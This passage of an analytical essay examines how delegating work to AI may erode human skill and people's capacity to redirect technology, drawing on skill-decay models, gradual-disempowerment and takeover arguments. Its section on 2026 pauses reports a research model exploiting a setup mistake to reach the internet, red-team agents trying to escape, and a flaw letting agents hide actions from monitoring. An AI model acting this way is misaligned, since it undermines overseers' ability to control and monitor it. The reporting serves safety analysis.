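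Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that simpler causes account for the data at least as well as his explanation. According to Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, their analysis includes parts shortages, strikes, and the grounding of aircraft already in service, which can lead airlines to ask for parts from unfinished planes. Forgetting plays a much smaller role once these are included. Costs also rose only slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. However, they had no figures from Lockheed on parts shortages for the L-1011, so they had to use a substitute measure. Supervisors also kept working on the production line during strikes, so a strike shows little about what happens when everyone with the knowledge is gone.

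The United States came closer to that situation with Fogbank, a secret material used in the W76 nuclear warhead. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reports that when the National Nuclear Security Administration needed to make Fogbank again to refurbish old warheads, it recognized that it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities. The agency spent $69 million on the production problems, and the first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008. Meanwhile, the Navy had to replace ageing parts in its existing warheads, according to Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts*.

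It is unclear how much of the delay came from lost know-how. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency says that many experienced staff had retired after it closed the original plant, which made restarting harder. GAO also found that the agency had kept few records of the process. But in a separate commentary, the Center argues that the audit shows terrible management, not a lack of expertise. GAO did find that the agency opened its new plant about a year late and failed to use a pilot plant as planned. The $69 million is therefore an uncertain guide to the cost of recovering lost knowledge.

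The recovery succeeded, and the agency says the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old. It cost only about 3% of the $2.1 billion that the agency estimates it spent on refurbishing warheads between 2003 and 2008. But the agency had laboratories full of skilled people, and it says it also had help from private industry. An enfeebled society would have far fewer such people and might need to recover many processes at once. Even a rich country can find a single industry hard to rebuild. Scott reports in *UK submarine production faces uphill climb* that Britain's submarine builders lost knowledge and skills, which raised the cost of new boats and delayed them.

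### A model in which failures preserve skill

If practice keeps backup skill alive, an AI that sometimes fails might leave people more capable than one that never does. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, explore this with a model of how skill and delegation affect each other:

change in H = α × (H + ε) × (1 − H) × (1 − D) − β × H × D

change in D = D × (1 − D) × [γ × (K − H) + δ × D]

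H is human skill, D is the share of tasks that people delegate, and K is the AI's ability, all on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first equation, people learn at a rate set by α on the tasks they still do, and forget at a rate set by β as they delegate. For a given amount of practice, they learn fastest when their skill is about 0.5, and the small number ε allows someone with no skill to start learning. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others are delegating, with γ and δ respectively setting the strength of these two effects. In this version, everyone delegates equally.

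If K is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with complete delegation. A society's starting point determines which one it reaches. When K reaches 1, full skill stops being stable.

Park and colleagues' better-known threshold, at a K of about 0.85, comes from computer simulations of 100 people with some random variation. Average skill stays above 0.80 when K is below 0.80, but falls to 0.59 at a K of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. The paper's title refers to a paradox in ecology, in which a richer food supply for prey can destabilize the populations of both prey and predators, much as improving the AI destabilizes human skill in the simulations.

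In simulations with a K of 0.9, average skill ends at 0.127 if the AI never fails. It ends at 0.16 if the AI is unavailable 5% of the time, and at 0.346 if the AI is unavailable 25% of the time, which is 2.7 times as high as with no failures. But failures still lower output if people always use the AI when it works and otherwise perform at their own level. Average performance would then be 0.90 with an AI that never fails and about 0.76 with one that fails a quarter of the time.

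Planned practice seems a better way to get the same benefit, because people can choose when to do it. In simulations by Park and colleagues, doing 20% of tasks without AI raises skill by 92%, from 0.159 to 0.305. They describe such rules as preserving the majority of human capability, but 0.305 is less than a third of full skill. In the same simulations, people have to do 40% of tasks without AI to keep skill above one-half.

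These numbers rest on weak estimates. Park and colleagues calculated each of their main forgetting rates from a single reported decline.

| Skill | Decline used | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17% after four sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Colonoscopy | 21% after 12 weeks | 0.02 per week |
| Spatial memory with satellite navigation | 30% over three years | 0.01 per month |
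| Flying | 38% over about 20 years | 0.002 per month |

The first figure comes from the Turkish school trial, where pupils with the ordinary AI tool probably learned less to begin with, rather than forgetting what they had learned. The second comes from the Polish colonoscopy study, which had no comparison group. The third is an interpretation of a correlation. For the fourth, Park and colleagues treat 38% of pilots failing a task as a 38% decline in the average pilot's skill, assuming that nearly all the pilots could once do the task.

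The simulations behind the threshold use a β of 0.03 and an α of 0.05 instead of these rates, in time steps with no fixed length. Park and colleagues varied the main settings and found thresholds between about 0.82 and 0.92, but this shows only that the threshold persists within their model. They also fitted the first equation to PISA mathematics scores from 15 countries, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The equation fits well, but many other things changed in those countries, and the fit does not test whether skill collapses at a threshold. They accept that the threshold is a hypothesis and that nobody has observed it.

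Their claim about recovery looks even weaker. They say that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, and that going from no skill to half of full skill takes about 2,000 steps. But solving their equation for people who stop delegating entirely gives about 92 steps. Under complete delegation, skill falls from full to 5% in about 100 steps, so in this model people relearn about as fast as they forget. Getting people to stop delegating may be harder than relearning, since complete delegation is stable while the AI works.

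All the failures in the model are simulated. Real outages could be a better test. When their AI went down, the customer-support workers described earlier kept at least some of what they had learned. But a short interruption to routine work is a poor guide to a long failure that affects power, transport and communications together.

### What could replace human backup

A second machine is one alternative to human skill as a backup. If two systems each have a 1% chance of a long failure in a given year and fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. If a tenth of each system's failures come from something that disables both, such as a faulty update or a power cut, the chance rises to about 0.11%. Even then, a society without backup skill would lose an average of 0.09% of output a year, less than the skilled society with a single system in the earlier example. For breakdowns with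 separate causes, spare machines are probably a better investment than human skill.

Backup machines are much less useful when they all make the same mistake. In Casner and colleagues' airspeed test, the cockpit had several indicators, but all were wrong. Two medical systems trained on the same past patients might both misread a new disease while working as their designers intended. And when only one machine is wrong, someone still has to compare it with the others. Five pilots failed to do this with the altimeters.

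Written instructions work best when someone has seen the fault before and there is time to look up the answer. Better records might have saved some of the money spent on Fogbank. But Bainbridge points out that procedures cannot cover every possibility, so operators have to fill the gaps. She also argues that people who learn about a process only in a classroom will probably not understand or remember much of it. Written knowledge is therefore most useful to people who already have some practical skill, and an enfeebled society would have few of them.

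AI could also retrain people when they need a skill again. This would work for a planned withdrawal of a system, or if one AI failed while another still worked. It would not help if the failure also disabled the AI doing the teaching, or if the emergency ended before anyone had learned enough. Regular exercises run by AI while everything still works would be safer. Bainbridge notes that a simulator cannot reproduce unknown faults, but it can give people practice in solving unfamiliar problems. The exercises take time away from ordinary work, so they save less time than retraining people only after a failure.

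Some failures happen too fast for people to intervene, however well they have maintained their skills. Bainbridge gives the example of a pressurized-water nuclear reactor, where a fault can become serious within seconds, so the plant needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says, nobody should build the plant.

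## Whether an enfeebled society could change the direction of its technology

People may want to change a technology even when it has not failed. Suppose AI systems breed a country's wheat and the harvest grows every year, but the new varieties are so alike that one fungus could kill them all. To get safer wheat, people would have to notice the danger, judge the AI systems' reports about it, think of another way to breed wheat, and carry it out.

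Changing the direction of a technology takes all four abilities. If people succeed at each step 80% of the time, independently, they complete all four about 41% of the time. If their chance of thinking of an alternative falls to 10%, they complete all four only about 5% of the time, and even perfect performance on the other three steps would raise that only to 10%. In practice the steps are not independent, because someone who knows little about wheat will probably do badly at several of them.

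### What each ability needs

To notice a problem, people need to know what normal looks like and to care about more than the numbers the machines are improving. A breeder who walks the fields may notice how alike the plants are, even though nobody asked her to count varieties. When AI does the breeding, most people see only the harvest figures, which look excellent. AI could also watch for trouble, and would probably spot a known disease sooner than she would, but its reports may omit a danger that nobody thought to include. Part of the ability to notice such dangers is what Rousse calls receptivity, which means being moved by a concern before working out whether it is useful. Software that removes every difficulty gives people fewer chances to practise it.

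To judge a report, people must know enough to recognize an implausible answer and ask the right next question. If machines estimate a 2% risk of crop failure, a plant breeder might ask which fungi the estimate covers, but someone who has never studied plants wouldn't know to ask. The experiments described earlier give some reason to worry about this ability in particular, since the programmers who learned with AI fell furthest behind on finding and explaining errors.

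The third ability is what Rousse calls linguistic articulation, the skill of putting a vague unease into words. People would need it even if an AI system could propose a thousand ways to breed wheat in an afternoon, because to choose among them they have to know what they want from wheat besides a large harvest, and they may not know this until they have put their unease into words. The phrase "sexual harassment", for example, helped women see mistreatment at work more clearly and organize against it. Rousse fears that people who let AI draft their positions and arguments will lose the skill, and would prefer AI that helps them find their own words.

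Russell worried that people would lose know-how, but Rousse thinks the deeper loss is the capacity to care about things in this active sense. People who had lost that capacity would have no reason to redirect anything, even if they still knew how. Rousse offers no measurements, and the Middlebury students who had used AI wrote clearer essays without it a week later, so help with writing does not always weaken people's own ability to write. However, writing about an assigned topic is different from finding words for a complaint that nobody has named yet.

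Carrying out a change takes practical skill, authority and persistence. Machines can supply the practical skill, and might run the new breeding programme better than people could. But people still have to get seed companies and farmers to go along, and stick with the plan through some poor harvests. That takes Rousse's other two skills, committing to a project without any guarantee that it will work and coordinating with people through requests and promises. If AI handles an organization's planning and communication, its members get little practice at either. Dependence on a machine also makes it hard to withdraw if it fails, or to replace while it still works.

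### Why institutions have served people

Even people with all four abilities need institutions that respond to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. People visibly control institutions through voting and consumer choice. They also have less visible control because governments need taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which gives governments a reason to provide schools and grant political rights. For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so the economy has consisted largely of people making things for other people. If machines do the work, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people can lose influence even if no machine rebels.

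A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to a competitor that hands decisions to faster machines, and states face similar pressure from rival states. A loss of human influence in one institution can also spread to another. If people lose their wages, the government could support them by taxing AI companies. But they would then depend on the government for income while the government no longer depended on their taxes, which would weaken their political influence.

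Much of this argument does not require anyone to become less able, as the table shows.

| Part of the argument | Would it hold if people stayed fully competent? |
|---|---|
| A state that lives on taxes from AI has less reason to listen to its citizens | Yes |
| A government with automated police and soldiers no longer needs people who might refuse orders | Yes |
| People who lose their wages have less say over what firms produce | Yes |
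| Firms and workers stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over | No, because this is itself a loss of competence |
| Laws and markets become too complex or too fast for people to follow | Partly, since even experts might fall behind, but less able people would do so sooner |
| Officials can review AI decisions only with the help of more AI | Partly, for the same reason |

Training everyone as an engineer would not be enough to keep people in control. An engineer who can run a power station has little bargaining power if a machine runs it more cheaply, because the owner loses nothing when the engineer goes on strike. Her skill is more useful for noticing that people are losing influence, and for understanding a proposed law well enough to object to it in time.

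Kulveit and colleagues support the claim about taxes by pointing to "rentier states", which depend on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but the effect is not inevitable. Norway has large oil revenues and a healthy democracy, perhaps because it was democratic before it found oil and still taxes its citizens heavily. Countries that secure people's influence before they automate might likewise keep it for longer.

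In the milder version of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, people stay wealthy, technology advances rapidly and GDP grows, but people gradually lose their say over what the economy is for. Growth figures would not show this loss, just as they would not show a loss of backup skills.

### Power over machines and power to use it

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes power over others, meaning the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, from the power to do things oneself. Power over people does not always disempower them. A good basketball coach, for example, has power over the players, but they consent to it and benefit from it.

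Enfeeblement mainly reduces people's ability to do things. The passengers on Russell's cruise ship may have no captain bullying them, and may even own the ship, but they cannot change course if none of them can navigate. Similarly, an enfeebled government could have full legal power over its machines but be able only to switch them off.

Bales uses "disenfranchisement" to mean humanity's loss of influence over how civilization develops. He mostly considers cases in which AI systems seize power, and concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI to gain an extreme amount of power, which he regards as speculative. He mentions but sets aside the possibility that widespread AI makes the world too complex for people to understand and shape. This could happen even if AI never sought power, and an enfeebled society would be more exposed to it.

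A loss of influence may also be temporary. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people delegate decisions all the time, and consider delegation an existential danger only if people permanently lose the means to revise it. The paper separates how much influence people have now from how likely they are to keep or regain it. Suppose software has planned a town's bus routes for ten years. The residents may have little influence over the routes today, but they can regain it if the town can cancel the contract and hire planners. If nobody knows how to plan routes any more, cancelling the contract would stop the buses without restoring the residents' influence.

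On this view, enfeeblement is most dangerous when it removes the people who would change the direction of technology. But it would be hard to know when a society had passed that point. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a long failure to recover does not prove that recovery is impossible, and they have no agreed scale for measuring people's influence.

### Faster research on fewer topics

Research is one of the first places where people choose technology's direction, and AI may already be affecting that choice. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers published since 1980 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model trained to recognize the use of AI from titles and abstracts identified about 311,000 papers, or 0.75%, that had used it. Scientists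 who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and began leading projects 1.37 years earlier.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another language model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew batches of papers and measured how widely the points in each batch were spread. The spread was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers than for the others. The gap appeared in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

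Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same earlier work cited each other 22% less often when that earlier work had used AI. They interpret this as a sign that many researchers are concentrating on the same popular problems without engaging much with one another.

The narrowing seems to be due mainly to the availability of data. AI use was concentrated in topics with plenty of data, and a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding explained almost none of the pattern. Scientists may therefore neglect questions for which data are scarce, such as the origins of natural phenomena. Hao and colleagues compare this to climbers all taking the same route up one mountain and leaving higher ones unexplored. They acknowledge that crowding also helps researchers check one another's results and turn them into practical solutions.

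A difference of 4.63% is small, and the study compares AI papers with other papers, not science as a whole before and after AI. AI papers made up less than 1% of the total, so they can hardly have narrowed science much so far. Hao and colleagues also accept that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Their method misses AI use that a title or abstract does not mention, they left out mathematics and computer science, and their results for generative AI, such as chatbots, are preliminary. AI that helps scientists collect new data, instead of only analysing existing data, might widen the range of topics.

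Still, a much greater narrowing could coexist with rapid progress. Suppose that one technology improves by 5% a year until it is three times as good as today, which takes about 22 years, and then cannot improve further. A rival starts half as good as the first technology is today and also improves by 5% a year once people work on it, but it could eventually be ten times as good as the first is today. People who work only on the first technology will see 22 years of steady progress, and they will not be able to tell from its performance that the rival could become better. If they switch only when the first technology reaches its limit, the rival will take another 37 years to catch up.

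To avoid getting stuck at the limit of one technology, someone has to think of a rival, argue for it while it is clearly worse, and keep working on it for decades. A society whose people had lost these abilities could keep improving the first technology through its machines, and would look successful until that technology reached its limit. The machines could explore both technologies, but only if their instructions justified spending decades on the one that performed worse.

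### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, people could still stop some AI development, at least briefly. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training, and OpenAI shelved a planned release. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a pause that OpenAI began in September, after a research model exploited a mistake in its setup to get some internet access. The company tightened its security, cut off internet access, and tested the new defences by having AI agents try to escape. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed, and training resumed on 1 October, less than a month after the incident.

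This is good evidence that a company can still notice a problem and stop, but weak evidence about an enfeebled society, because OpenAI's engineers are among the most skilled people in their field. Even they did not notice every problem. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found several new flaws in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI reported fixing every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

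A pause changes how fast technology develops, which is one part of redirecting it, but choosing a different approach takes much more. OpenAI made its existing approach more secure and then continued with it, without having to conceive of another kind of AI, build it, or persuade anyone to use it. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that by early December, OpenAI had agreed to offer its Astra models to more developers and businesses.

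OpenAI had also launched a newer model, GPT-6.2, but sales were disappointing. cash.ch's *OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion in late November, about 20% below its target. Anthropic had raised about $107 billion by selling shares to the public. A company that is missing its targets, or has just taken that much money from investors, will find a long pause harder to justify than a short one.

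More than 1,100 employees of AI companies also asked for means to pace development. They presumably understand the technology far better than the public does, and they probably wouldn't have asked if they thought the existing means were adequate. They seem to lack authority, and coordination between rival companies, more than they lack knowledge. This fits the part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument that holds for fully competent people.

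### Relying on advisers

One objection is that the public has long steered technologies it did not understand. In 1987, governments agreed to cut production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although few voters could have explained the chemistry. People relied on experts, and an enfeebled society could rely on AI advisers, which might be better informed and more patient than any expert. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose developing AI delegates that could argue for people's interests. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that people can have meaningful influence over a system without understanding every part of it. People need institutions through which they can set objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements.

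But someone must be able to tell good advice from bad. In the ozone case, chemists could check one another's measurements, and governments employed scientists who could follow the dispute. Most voters only needed to know whom to trust. If no human experts were left, AI advisers would have to check one another, and people would have to decide which to believe.

People can make some checks without much expertise, such as counting how often an adviser's forecasts come true. Suppose one adviser is right 90% of the time and another 70%. After fifty forecasts each, the better adviser will almost always have the higher score. With daily weather forecasts, this comparison takes less than two months. If each forecast concerns a choice of technology whose results take ten years to appear, and people make one such choice at a time, the comparison takes five centuries.

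People can also consult several advisers. If three are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 97% of the time. If the advisers share half of their mistakes, perhaps because they learned from the same data, the figure falls to about 94%. When all three make the same mistake, their agreement makes the advice look more reliable than usual.

Even with better advice, people would still have to decide what they want. An adviser might correctly estimate that safer wheat would reduce the harvest by 5%, but whether that is worthwhile depends on how people weigh a small risk of famine against cheaper bread. They could ask the adviser to predict their choice, but if they did this every time, they would get little practice at working out their own view and have less chance to notice when the prediction was wrong.

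Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that AI could be dangerous even if it always acted in humanity's interest. Once AI makes better decisions than people do, anyone who insists on deciding for themselves gets a worse result, so people delegate more and more and lose the skill of deciding. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot look after their own interests. He considers the loss of autonomy a harm that no reward could make up for. Many people would disagree, since patients who follow a good doctor's advice do not usually feel that they have lost their freedom. But patients can get a second opinion, and a court can remove a bad guardian. If all of humanity were under AI guardianship, some people would still need to be able to judge the AI's decisions and remove it if it were a bad guardian.

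A society could still change the direction of wheat breeding even if most people knew nothing about it, as long as a few breeders practised judging the machines' work, disagreed in public, and had the authority to order a change. Without such a group, AI advisers might still steer technology in directions that people liked. But people would have no independent way to tell whether this was happening, and if it stopped, they would depend on the same advisers to find out and correct it.
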